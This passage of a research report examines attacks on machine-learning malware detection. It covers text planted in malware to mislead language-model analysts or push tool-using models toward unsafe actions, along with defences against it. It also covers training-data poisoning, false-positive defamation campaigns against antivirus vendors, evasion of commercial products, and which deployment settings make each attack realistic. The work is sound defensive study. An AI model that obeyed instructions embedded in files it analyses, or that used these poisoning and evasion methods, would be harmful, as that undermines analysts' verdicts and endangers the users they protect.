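The result is convincing evidence that models can resist direct orders and still be deceived. It is weaker evidence about security products, because the models received only static facts extracted by the researchers' own software, with no sandbox record or digital signature check. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also no longer new, since Check Point Research was already describing analysts' use of it in June 2025. Even without an attack, it failed to identify 15 of the 50 programs as malicious.

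### Misleading a model that can use tools

A model that chooses its own tools can do more damage than one that only writes a summary. Santos-Grueiro tested whether text in a program could make such a model propose an unsafe action. The two programs in each test pair had the same recorded behaviour, but only one contained the attacker's text.

The main test used 20 programs and two models, giving 40 attacked cases and 40 clean ones. With no special protection, the models proposed the planted action in 35 of the attacked cases and none of the clean ones, which rules out the possibility that they would have proposed it anyway.

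The programs were synthetic, which allowed matching pairs to be compared but leaves open how real malware would perform. Santos-Grueiro later tested 16 more programs with output from three widely used analysis tools. In this more realistic setup, the attack meant to elicit unsafe actions produced no unsafe proposals. The 35 out of 40 result is therefore good evidence of a weakness but a poor estimate of how often it would appear in practice.

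The study also found that a model can mistake one misleading string for several pieces of evidence, even when it isn't following instructions in the malware. Suppose malware contains a string naming a type of attack that it cannot carry out. One tool lists the string, a decompiler displays it in the code, and a third program copies it into a summary. The model may treat these three records of the same string as three pieces of evidence. Antivirus engines that copy one another's verdicts similarly appear to agree independently.

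### Keeping file contents from acting as instructions

SentinelLABS and Fetterman both recommend treating everything in a file as evidence and never as an instruction. To apply this, a system can mark the file's contents as untrusted data and keep the analyst's instructions separate. When Santos-Grueiro did this, the number of unsafe proposals fell from 35 to 15, but a model still acted on the attacker's text in more than a third of the attacked cases.

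Santos-Grueiro added a stronger protection outside the model, a separate program that checked each proposed action against what the analyst had authorised. It blocked all 15 remaining proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests in the matching tests. The model could still misinterpret the file, but the error could no longer trigger an unauthorised command. The program protects the analyst's computer better than it protects the verdict, because it does not check the model's conclusions.

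To deal with repeated evidence, Santos-Grueiro recorded where each observation came from and counted those with the same origin only once. The table shows how many claims each rule accepted from the same drafts.

| Claims tested | Accepted when each record counts separately | Accepted when records with a common origin count once |
|---|---|---|
| 40 false claims, main test | 23 | 0 |
| 40 supported claims, main test | 40 | 40 |
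| 32 false claims, combined output of three analysis tools | 32 | 0 |
| 32 supported claims, combined output of three analysis tools | 32 | 32 |

The rule depends on accurate records of where each observation came from, which Santos-Grueiro's design provided. An attacker could place the same false claim in several apparently unrelated parts of a program, and grouping by origin might then fail. The system would also need to check whether any of that text affects what the program does.

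Instructing the model to be careful is less reliable. Choi and colleagues found that prompting the model to verify what it read roughly halved the number of "harmless" verdicts, but 42.9% of the malicious programs still received one. They recommend separating facts that the system has checked from claims that the file's author could have made up. For example, a valid digital signature from a product's developer is much better evidence than the product's name inside the file, which is only a claim.

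### Removing comments and strings

A system can avoid some attacks by never showing the text to the model. Removing comments from a script would have removed the injected text in both Hades and GuardBreaker without changing what the malware does. A separate check could examine the removed comments, because text addressed to a language model is itself suspicious.

Misleading text is harder to remove from compiled programs. Their strings may contain the web address the malware contacts or the names of files it steals, so removing every string would discard useful evidence. A company could show the model only the strings the program's code uses, but an attacker could add code that appears to use the misleading text.

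Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect injected text because it must be in plain text for the model to read it. This is true of obvious instructions but less helpful against a false product description, which need not contain any instructions. According to Santos-Grueiro, researchers have bypassed both a filter that looks for set patterns and a neural network trained to recognise injected text, although they tested only 20 generated programs.

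Harmless software can also contain suspicious-looking text. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a system that prepares JavaScript packages for a language model. Its threat model assumes that attackers may use text resembling prompts or waste the model's capacity with large blocks of data. It also assumes that harmless packages may contain many of the same patterns, and the system does not treat these patterns alone as proof of malice. For instance, a program that uses a chatbot may well contain instructions for it.

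### What to do when the model refuses

A refusal means that the model did not finish its analysis, so a system should never record it as a clean verdict. This mistake is easy to make if the software handles only two answers. A program that checks for "True" to identify malware might treat every other reply as harmless, including a refusal, an error or an incomplete response.

*Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) recommends flagging refusals for a person to review, while acknowledging that this takes time and may let the attacker finish. Attackers could exploit the delay by submitting many files designed to cause refusals. If an analyst needs ten minutes per file, 1,000 such files would take about 167 hours. A sandbox or a different model could examine refused files first and leave only the unresolved ones for people.

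Bianco also wants security teams to control their models' safety limits and to be able to lift particular limits under authorised circumstances. This could prevent many unnecessary refusals, because an analyst has a legitimate reason to read dangerous code. It would not stop text written to produce a false verdict, and a model with fewer limits would need stricter control over its tools. Refusals also occur without an attack. When Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses.

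### Combining the model with other analysis

Other detection methods do not depend on how a model interprets a sentence. Socket says that signature rules, checks for scrambled code and behavioural rules all still work against the Hades file. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that such methods may also be cheaper and more reliable than using a complex model for every problem.

The layers are not completely independent, however, because one change to a malicious file can cause both a language model and a signature scanner to miss it, for different reasons. When Choi and colleagues added their false account to the Windows programs, Microsoft's Defender also stopped detecting 10 of the 39 it had originally caught. They attribute this to the change in the files' structure, since a conventional scanner would not have interpreted the account. A company would be safer if a harmless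 verdict from the model could never cancel a detection by another method, and if files that only the model had cleared still went to a sandbox.

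## What attackers have been observed to do

Attackers have put text intended for language models that may read their files into malware such as Hades and GuardBreaker. Evidence of attacks on classifiers and clustering systems is older and harder to interpret. Much of it comes from researchers' own tests, and some events remain unexplained. The table grades the main cases by what is known about them.

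| Date | Event | Grade | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Unknown people altered harmless programs to look infected | Malicious act | Antivirus products blocked or misclassified genuine software |
| 2009–2013 | Former employees blamed Kaspersky for such attacks | Allegation, which the company denies | None established |
| By January 2010 | Kaspersky tested whether rivals copied its verdicts | Demonstration | Up to 14 companies flagged harmless files |
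| 2019 | Researchers bypassed products from Cylance and Proofpoint | Demonstration | The products missed malicious files or emails |
| 2020 | Someone flooded VirusTotal with altered ransomware | Unclear | An unusual rise in reports of one family |
| 2021 | Kaspersky's researchers attacked their own company's model | Demonstration | The model missed most of the altered malware |
| 2025–2026 | Malware authors added text aimed at language models | Mostly malicious acts | None established against a product |

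MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains few malicious cases involving malware detection. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, labels each case an incident or an exercise. Of the first 30 cases, 23 are exercises, and only one of the seven incidents concerns malware detection. Not every incident is an attack; in one, researchers found that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account.

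### A flood of altered ransomware

In the one incident that concerns malware detection, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of a ransomware family and found that someone had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time and equivalent strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee concluded that someone had used an automatic tool to rewrite one original program many times. Some of the variants did not run, but they were still labeled as part of the family.

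MITRE calls the case "VirusTotal Poisoning", although its account doesn't show that the files damaged a model or a set of clusters. Nobody has identified the uploader or the motive. The uploader may have wanted to distort training data, but could also have been a criminal checking whether the variants evaded detection, or a student trying out the tool. Broken variants couldn't infect anyone, but they are only weak evidence that the uploader didn't intend to, because automatic rewriting can break a program without its user noticing.

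Poisoning might not have worked anyway. The files had the right family name, and Košťál and Jureček found that altered malware with correct labels generally improved their classifiers. A filter like the one Joyce and colleagues used for EMBER2024 might also have discarded many of the variants as near-duplicates. The flood was more likely to mislead people who tracked the family by counting samples, because they would have thought it was spreading.

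MITRE gives no references for this case, which makes the details hard to check. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description almost word for word and credits the same McAfee team, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Harmless programs altered to look infected

The strongest evidence of a malicious attack concerns defamation. Several antivirus companies discovered, mostly in 2012 and 2013, that someone was causing them to flag harmless software.

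The industry already knew that false verdicts could spread. Kaspersky had complained that competitors copied its detections, and it ran a test to prove this. According to an August 2015 Reuters story, published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, instead credits a German computer magazine with creating the files.

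Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. His company sent slightly altered harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web never had. This suggests that a false verdict can spread even if nobody plants the first one, so some of the 14 companies in Kaspersky's test may have made their own mistakes instead of copying.

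In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined some printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's anti-malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file, and Microsoft had classified the altered copy as malicious. The genuine file looked so similar that the antivirus program quarantined it too. Over the next few months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered in this way.

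Other companies had similar experiences. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer said his company received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, until early 2013. The waves stopped after AVG introduced special filters and improved its detection engine. Kaspersky said an unknown party had caused it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam in November 2012.

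The method is much like AndroVenom, which Lan and colleagues later used on Android apps. They only simulated the last step, in which a detector flags the genuine program, but in Microsoft's case this happened on customers' computers. The printer case is therefore good evidence that an outsider can get a file into a company's collection and make the company's product flag legitimate software. It does not show that the attacker changed a trained classifier, because an automatically generated signature could have caused the same mistake.

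### The allegation against Kaspersky

Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly carried out attacks like these for more than ten years. They said that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish rivals for copying. They also said that staff spent weeks or months studying how competitors' products worked, then altered important files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal.

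Their account gives a motive and matches the method that Batchelder described. But both sources declined to discuss any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. The company denied the whole story. The Register (2015) quotes Eugene Kaspersky calling the accusations "complete nonsense" and objecting to the use of anonymous sources.

Sharov also doubted the allegation. He argued that this kind of attack works only against careless companies that don't analyse each file themselves. This shows why some companies were vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about who attacked them. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Nobody has publicly identified the culprit, so the evidence that the attacks happened is much stronger than the evidence for the allegation.

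### Commercial products that researchers bypassed

Researchers have provided clearer evidence that learned detectors in real products can fail. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber found a string that, when added to malicious files, caused Cylance's detector to miss them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) explains that the product contained a list of trusted software to prevent false positives, and that material associated with that list could make malware look harmless. Home users could buy the product, so anyone could study a copy.

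The 2021 attack on Kaspersky's model needed less access. Some products calculate a file's features on the customer's computer and send them to the company's servers, where the model runs. An outsider can learn what the features are without seeing the model. Kaspersky's researchers showed that knowing the features was enough to get most of the malware they altered past the model.

In the Proofpoint case, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of an email filter's model using information that the product attached to emails. They then used the copy to design malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. Raff and colleagues note that other parts of Proofpoint's detection system were not under attack.

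MITRE also lists a 2020 exercise in which Palo Alto Networks' researchers attacked a model they had built to resemble the one used in the company's malware detection system. MITRE names the system itself as the target, but the result is less direct evidence about the product because the researchers attacked a substitute.

These cases show that the first attack can take a lot of work and later ones little, though none shows that a criminal used the same methods. Skylight's researchers had to study Cylance's product to find their string, but a criminal who learned it could have added it to any number of files with almost no extra effort.

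### The argument that real attackers keep things simple

Many academic attacks rely on gradients, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals generally use simpler methods, and that researchers should pay more attention to what attacks cost. They support their argument with three main case studies.

One account describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The last layer is a classifier that reads a post and immediately accepts or blocks it, which researchers often imagine is the whole system. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour that differs from ordinary users'. An attacker who sent thousands of test posts would probably be stopped at the first layer. Blocked attackers also don't learn which layer stopped them, and repeating the same post may produce a different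 response. An email service could protect a malware classifier in much the same way, but attackers can test an antivirus product far more easily because they can run it on their own computers.

The case study with the most direct evidence about criminals concerns a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues examined about 4,600 of them to find 100 that someone might have designed to mislead the detector. Phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of company names, or left the names out. The counts for each trick add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

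This sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it could have missed the most successful attacks, which the detector would have confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients. It is rarely possible to tell from an altered page how its author chose the alterations, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the author.

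The remaining case study is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, while the third-placed team used 608 and the fourth used 9,982. Query counts leave out the attacker's time and expertise, however, which may cost much more than the queries. The winners were two Kaspersky scientists who finished after 42 days, whereas third place went to one person who finished in 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they spent some of that time waiting to see how others did.

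Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, makes a similar point about malware in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He thinks an attacker who can calculate a misleading change still has to build a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, which takes more effort. Since many ordinary attacks already get past detectors, he sees little reason to prioritise this kind.

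Incidents outside malware detection fit the same pattern. In one of MITRE's cases, a man defeated an identity-checking system by wearing the same wig in a selfie and in the photograph on a forged driving licence. He obtained at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments.

### What the argument leaves open

Attackers can search for weaknesses without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, and Yang and colleagues tested antivirus products using only the products' verdicts. Criminals who don't compute gradients may therefore still probe a detector and adapt to its output.

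The three main case studies also concern social media posts and phishing pages, not malware. A fourth, in an appendix, covers a malware contest in which experts easily misled detectors that were designed with attackers in mind. This supports the claim that expertise can replace elaborate algorithms.

Part of the criticism applies mainly to research on images. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63% tested on image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Malware research may have different weaknesses, such as changing features without building a working file.

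More recent statements do not necessarily add evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and co-authors for this and does not report a new search for incidents.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

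For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. The researchers asked what outsiders could see or change, then compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers.

All six types of attack in the survey, including poisoning, backdoors and evasion, were possible against some participants' systems. But researchers often assumed the attacker had too much access. The table gives the main figures. Percentages are of all participants, including those who skipped questions.

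| What outsiders could do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Access the training data | 6.6% |
| Access the training data and submit inputs, as many backdoors require | 4.7% |
| Submit inputs to the model | 39.5% |
| Attempt white-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Attempt black-box evasion | 34.6% |

Participants usually allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many papers on black-box evasion assumed. The survey therefore supports the view that transfer attacks, which don't require querying the target, deserve more study.

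Thirteen of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison let the attacker change between 10% and 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of participants drew that much of their data from public sources. This mismatch is a weaker objection to much of the malware research, where attackers often planted 1% or less of the data. The objection to large query budgets applies better, for example to the attack in *RAMP*.

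Grosse and colleagues' figures for training data may understate antivirus companies' exposure. The main results combine all industries, and only 13.7% of participants, or about 37 people, worked in cybersecurity. An antivirus company usually can't keep strangers' data out of its training set, though a bank may be able to. Grosse and colleagues recognise that outsiders can also influence training data through public sources. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources.

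### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most applications do not immediately need models that resist deliberate attacks. Such models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If attacks are rare, those extra mistakes may do more harm than the attacks. For the simplest case, they give the break-even point as

A × p = z

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model classifies attacks as accurately as other inputs. It leaves out the cost of training.

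The formula helps explain why Google rejected adversarial training for Magika. The training lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, and about one file in 50 would have had to be an attack to justify that loss, even if the training had stopped every attack, which it didn't.

The simple formula also treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake. With the same 95% accuracy and 1% attack rate, the acceptable loss becomes

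(10 × 0.01 × 0.95) / (0.99 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.087

or 8.7 percentage points. A company's decision may thus depend more on the cost of an infection than on how often attacks occur.

Raff and colleagues rate black-box and gray-box evasion as realistic threats to a typical company, and poisoning as unrealistic. They base these ratings on judgement rather than measured attack rates. They looked for real examples of gray-box and black-box poisoning and found none, but they excluded MITRE cases without detailed references, which would have ruled out the case of the many altered ransomware files. The altered printer file suggests that planted files are a more realistic danger for antivirus companies than for most businesses.

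Raff and colleagues' conclusion about malware detection is more qualified than their paper's title. They argue that criminals can usually avoid detection more easily by packing a program than by attacking a model. But they treat Cylance as an exception. Attackers could study its product, so a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. Many antivirus companies distribute detectors to customers, so the exception could also apply to them. Raff and colleagues also expect that attacking models will eventually become the easiest option if companies strengthen only their other defences.

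### Why successful attacks may leave no public record

Public databases contain few relevant incidents. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is evidence against widespread, obvious attacks, but the database can include only incidents that somebody noticed, understood and reported.

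Public reports will tend to include more defamation than backdoors, even if both are equally common, because defamation is much easier to notice. When an antivirus product quarantines printer software, customers complain. A successful backdoor causes no complaints, so the company may never learn about the malware it misses. If an analyst later finds that malware, the failure may look like drift or an ordinary detection error.

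Many organisations may also lack the means to investigate. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Antivirus companies are probably better prepared, but they would still need to keep old training data and model versions to work out why a detector made a particular mistake.

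Companies do not always publish what they find. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that leading antivirus companies had met privately in October 2013 to discuss the false positives and plan a response. Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he thought it was more important to fix the industry's reliance on trust. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they left outsiders with less evidence.

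A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose companies notice 5% of successful backdoors and publish one in ten of those they notice. Each backdoor then has a 0.5% chance of becoming public. The chance that 100 successful backdoors produce no public report is

0.995¹⁰⁰ = 61%

Now suppose companies notice 90% of defamation attacks and publish 30% of those, so that 27% become public. The chance that ten successful attacks all go unreported is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. In this example, a lack of reports would be very weak evidence against backdoors but fairly good evidence against frequent defamation.

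The same calculation cannot show that hidden backdoors exist, because the public record could look the same whether there had been 100 unnoticed attacks or none. Most criminals still have good reason not to bother with a backdoor, since they can pack or rewrite their malware instead, but that reason weakens as automatic tools make attacks on models easier. Forecasts of how fast this will happen deserve caution. In 2020, the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or misleading inputs by 2022, and the known incidents fall far short of that.

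Antivirus companies could get better evidence by studying malware that their detectors first classified as harmless with high confidence. The phishing study left out such cases because it looked only at uncertain ones. Analysts could start with files like the initially undetected ones in EMBER2024 and check how many used ordinary packing, how many contained changes that affected only a model's verdict, and whether any shared a pattern with harmless files in an earlier training set.

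## Which deployments make which assumptions realistic

An attack that works on one malware system may be impossible on another, because organisations differ in where they get files, who labels them and how often they rebuild their models. The five questions about realism therefore have different answers for an antivirus company, an app store and a university archive. An attack is called realistic here if an outsider could carry it out with the access the setting normally gives, conditional if it depends on something that varies between operators, and unrealistic if the setting gives outsiders no way to carry it out.

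### Training on public files and verdicts

A model is most exposed when its builder takes both files and labels from a multi-engine scanning service. Because VirusTotal displays each engine's verdict, an attacker can check a planted file's likely label before any dataset builder collects it. An attacker can also prepare evasion easily by practising on the trained classifiers that Joyce and colleagues published with EMBER2024.

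A false label has to last, but how long depends on whether it makes malware look harmless or a harmless file look malicious. Joyce and colleagues fetched each file's VirusTotal report within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, and they used the newer verdicts as labels. An attacker would have gained nothing by hiding malware from the engines for only a week, because every file that looked harmless needed a new scan after at least 30 days. Joyce and colleagues set no such requirement for files that already looked malicious, so a false malicious verdict might have stayed in the records without a second scan.

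The effect of a few planted files also depends on the file format. Each week, Joyce and colleagues drew 15,000 malicious 32-bit Windows programs but only 250 malicious Linux programs, which were much rarer in their collection. If an attacker got one file a week into the training set for a year, those 52 files would be 0.003% of the 1,560,000 training files for 32-bit Windows, but 0.2% of the 26,000 for Linux. The Linux share is more than three times the 0.06% that changed detectors' verdicts on single programs in Yang and colleagues' *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, although *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested only Windows detectors.

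Nobody rebuilds the public datasets on a fixed schedule, so an attacker can't know when someone will next collect files. But a poisoned dataset could go on producing poisoned models for years. Before EMBER2024, the newest large public dataset with both harmless and malicious files was about six years old.

### Large vendors

A large security company collects only some of the files that its product scans on customers' computers. According to Microsoft's guide to sample submission, Defender first tries to classify a file on the customer's computer. If it can't, it sends Microsoft a short description of the file, including its size, its signer and where it came from. Microsoft requests the file only if the description isn't enough to classify it. By default, Defender sends programs and scripts automatically and asks the user before sending anything likely to contain personal information. Kaspersky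 collects statistics and some files from customers who accept the terms of its cloud service.

Getting a file into a security company's training set is harder than getting it to the company. Microsoft treats samples as customer data and follows each organisation's retention choices, so a file Microsoft receives may never be used to train a model.

Vendors with their own sources may still use public ones. CrowdStrike (2022) describes a collection of billions of files, with sources ranging from customers' systems to public malware collections. About 86 million new files arrive each day. The company selects harmless and malicious examples from this collection, and the labelled part grows by tens of millions of files in every training cycle. A thousand planted files would make up less than 0.01% of one cycle's additions, even if CrowdStrike selected all of them.

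Labelling at these companies usually draws on more than one source. CrowdStrike's *From Data to Deployment* (2022) describes automatic labelling, followed by a search for conflicting labels and a review by experts. The company retrains its models frequently and has cut the training time to one day. Sophos reports that labels can take days or months to settle, and that it deploys dozens of model updates a month. A false label might therefore affect one model and be gone before the next is trained. However, CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that close supervision makes a system worse at detecting new malware.

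Attackers have already tried to get past such a process at Microsoft. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes fake telemetry that imitated the reports security software sends from customers' computers. The senders wanted to build a good reputation for a digital certificate quickly, presumably so that malware signed with it would look harmless. The talk's abstract (reproduced in InfoconDB, 2018) describes such telemetry as an attempt to poison Microsoft's training data.

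Microsoft's team noticed the fake reports because its models could not classify an unusually high share of the traffic. The attackers had guessed some of the main features, including the certificate and the timing of reports. The team added models that used other features, and these filtered the fake reports out of the training data. It is unclear whether the reports had changed a model by then.

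This is better evidence of attempted poisoning than the many altered ransomware files on VirusTotal, because the investigators were confident about the attackers' purpose. The attackers also did not have to plant any files, since a company that learns from reports about files can learn from false reports. Most academic threat models leave out this route.

Microsoft also combines many classifiers that use different features and training data. In the team's tests, the combination withstood the compromise of one member at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding ten classifiers with random outputs lowered recall only from 96.2% to 95.8%. Random outputs are a mild test, though, because an attacker would try to push every output in the same direction.

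### Models that attackers can examine

An email or cloud scanner that uses a published model gives attackers white-box knowledge only while the published copy matches the one in use. Google has changed the copy of Magika that Gmail uses, so an attacker now has to practise on substitute models. Feedback is still easy to get, because anyone can email a file to a second account and see whether it arrives.

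Attacks on labels are a poor fit for Magika because it learns file types, so changing an antivirus verdict would not change any of its labels. Poisoning is conceivable, since Nasr and colleagues followed Magika's published collection method and gathered files from VirusTotal and GitHub, both of which accept strangers' files. An attacker would have to get files with misleading types into such a collection, and nobody has tested this.

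*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that security researchers should study the whole system rather than small changes to one model's input. Gmail's interface, for example, immediately refuses a file named "sample.exe", so an attacker would gain nothing by making Magika misclassify it.

Endpoint products, which run on customers' own computers, can expose a model to attackers even if the company never publishes it. Parikh and colleagues note that such a model works without an internet connection, but that attackers can test files against it as often as they like without anyone noticing. Microsoft says in a blog post on hardened models that attackers usually adjust their malware offline until products miss it, and that some criminals sell this as a service. Attackers targeting a model in the cloud must either skip the testing or do it where the company can watch.

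Many products therefore combine local and cloud detection. Microsoft runs lightweight models on the computer and larger ones in the cloud that can examine a file's full contents. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR can use a local model and pattern rules when its cloud service is unavailable, and Arctic Wolf's *Architecture* describes another product with a local model and cloud scoring. On a computer that is always offline, as in some factories, an attacker faces only the local part, which is easier to study.

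The cloud part can include models that are too resource-intensive or too narrow to use alone. Microsoft deployed three monotonic classifiers, which attackers cannot mislead by adding harmless-looking material. They detect less malware overall than ordinary classifiers, but one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

Vendors disagree about how often a local model needs replacing. BlackBerry's *Predictive AI in Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that one generation of its Cylance model worked for six to 18 months without an update, and suggests that frequent updates may be a sign of an immature model. BlackBerry is describing its own product, but old models do seem to stay in use. *Scoring files with Endpoint Defense AI*, from Arctic Wolf, which later bought Cylance, lists a Windows model with a 2023 date in its file name and macOS models with dates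 in 2021. If those are the dates when the company built the models, a weakness in one could stay useful to attackers for years, and a poisoner might have to wait just as long for a new model.

### App stores

An app store differs from the other settings because each app is submitted under a developer's identity, or at least a claimed one. The store can close an account after one malicious submission, so the attacker may need a new identity after each failed test. The attacker still learns whether the store accepted the app, and evasion is realistic for anyone willing to register.

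Poisoning would be harder to hide. A developer could submit a few harmless apps without looking unusual, but hundreds of near-copies would stand out, and spreading them over many accounts takes money and effort. Attackers might still get past a store's identity checks by impersonating registered businesses, as Microsoft reports they have done to obtain trusted signing certificates.

How the store labels apps may matter more than how it checks developers. An attacker has to deceive the store's own reviewers if they assign the labels, but if the store uses verdicts from VirusTotal, the attacker can upload altered apps there without a developer account, as Lan and colleagues did.

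### Private sandboxes

An organisation that examines only files from its own incidents still runs attackers' malware in its sandbox, and attackers sometimes write that malware specifically for its computers. Evasion is therefore as realistic as in any other setting, although the attacker gets less feedback.

An outsider may learn almost nothing from a system that takes in their files. With VirusTotal's Private Scanning, only the organisation using it can see the reports, and both files and reports normally disappear after 24 hours. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.4% of participants had systems that accepted outsiders' inputs without showing them the results. But a sandbox can give a program internet access, and if the program contacts its author's server, the author learns that someone has run it.

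A small collection is also easier for one attacker to dominate. Suppose an organisation trains a model on 400 files from its own incidents, and one persistent group sent 80 of them. That is a fifth of the training data, a share that would be impossible at a large vendor. If the organisation's analysts labelled those files correctly, the files would probably improve the model. For a clean-label backdoor, the organisation would also have to keep harmless programs that the attacker sent.

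Systems that analyse private files can also use public data. Private Scanning looks for similar files in VirusTotal's public collection and uses them to suggest which campaign or group a file belongs to. An attacker who had uploaded misleading files similar to the private one could influence that suggestion without access to the organisation. The model may also come from outside. Of Grosse and colleagues' participants, 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data, and a third-party model could already contain a backdoor.

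### Archived research collections

When a researcher clusters an archived collection once, attackers cannot add files or react to the result, and there is no product to evade or later version to poison. Attackers could have contaminated the collection only before it closed, which for EMBER2024 was in December 2024.

Deliberate contamination is unlikely, because distorting a single study rarely helps a criminal. Files that someone uploaded for another reason are a more likely problem. An archive that took public uploads in 2020 could contain some of the altered ransomware from that year. Researchers can look for such files by checking whether a cluster's files share a compile time or arrived within a few days of each other. EMBER2024 records when each file first reached VirusTotal, so arrival dates are easy to compare.

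Updating the labels can also expose a closed collection to new outside influence. File fingerprints guarantee that a program downloaded today is the one in the archive, but its antivirus verdicts may have changed. A researcher who replaces the archived verdicts with new ones gets corrections, but also any false verdicts that have spread since.

### The seven settings compared

| Setting | Evasion | Label manipulation | Training poisoning | Cluster distortion |
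|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public files with aggregated verdicts | Realistic: the attacker can train on the same data | Realistic for defamation, conditional for malware: depends on the threshold | Conditional: files must survive sampling and filters | Conditional: a bridge must survive the same filters |
| Large vendor | Realistic: anyone can obtain the product, though cloud tests are visible | Conditional: other evidence may overrule false verdicts | Conditional: files or reports must survive selection | Conditional: depends on whether public uploads can change clusters |
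| Email or cloud scanner with a published model | Realistic while the copies match, conditional afterwards | Unrealistic: the labels are file types | Conditional: depends on collection from public sites | Unrealistic: the model forms no clusters |
| Endpoint model | Realistic: the attacker can test in private | Conditional: depends on the vendor's labels | Conditional: the next model may be a year away | Unrealistic on the device: it forms no clusters |
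| App store | Realistic: any registered developer can submit | Conditional: depends on borrowed verdicts | Conditional: needs accounts that look unrelated | Conditional: needs the same accounts |
| Private sandbox | Realistic, but with little feedback | Conditional: depends on borrowed verdicts | Conditional: depends on retraining with incident files | Conditional: depends on comparison with public files |
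| Archived collection, clustered once | Unrealistic: no detector is in use | Unrealistic, unless the researcher fetches new verdicts | Unrealistic: nobody retrains a model | Conditional: the files must predate the archive's closure |

Many of the conditional judgements depend on whether the operator lets public uploads, or verdicts on them, into its own data. Outsiders often can't find this out, which makes poisoning less attractive to attackers but also makes it hard for customers to judge how exposed a product is.

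### Closed models with public verdicts

A company may keep its model, features and training data secret, but if its engine takes part in VirusTotal, anyone can see how the engine classifies a file. Some detection names may also indicate which part of the product detected the file. An example report from Joyce and colleagues contains a Microsoft name that ends in "!ml", which appears to mark a verdict from machine learning.

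An attacker can collect a closed model's public verdicts on files that are already public and use them to train a substitute model. The company sees no suspicious tests because the attacker has submitted nothing. Even if the substitute is imperfect, this attack is closer to gray-box than to black-box.

### Going undetected for one week

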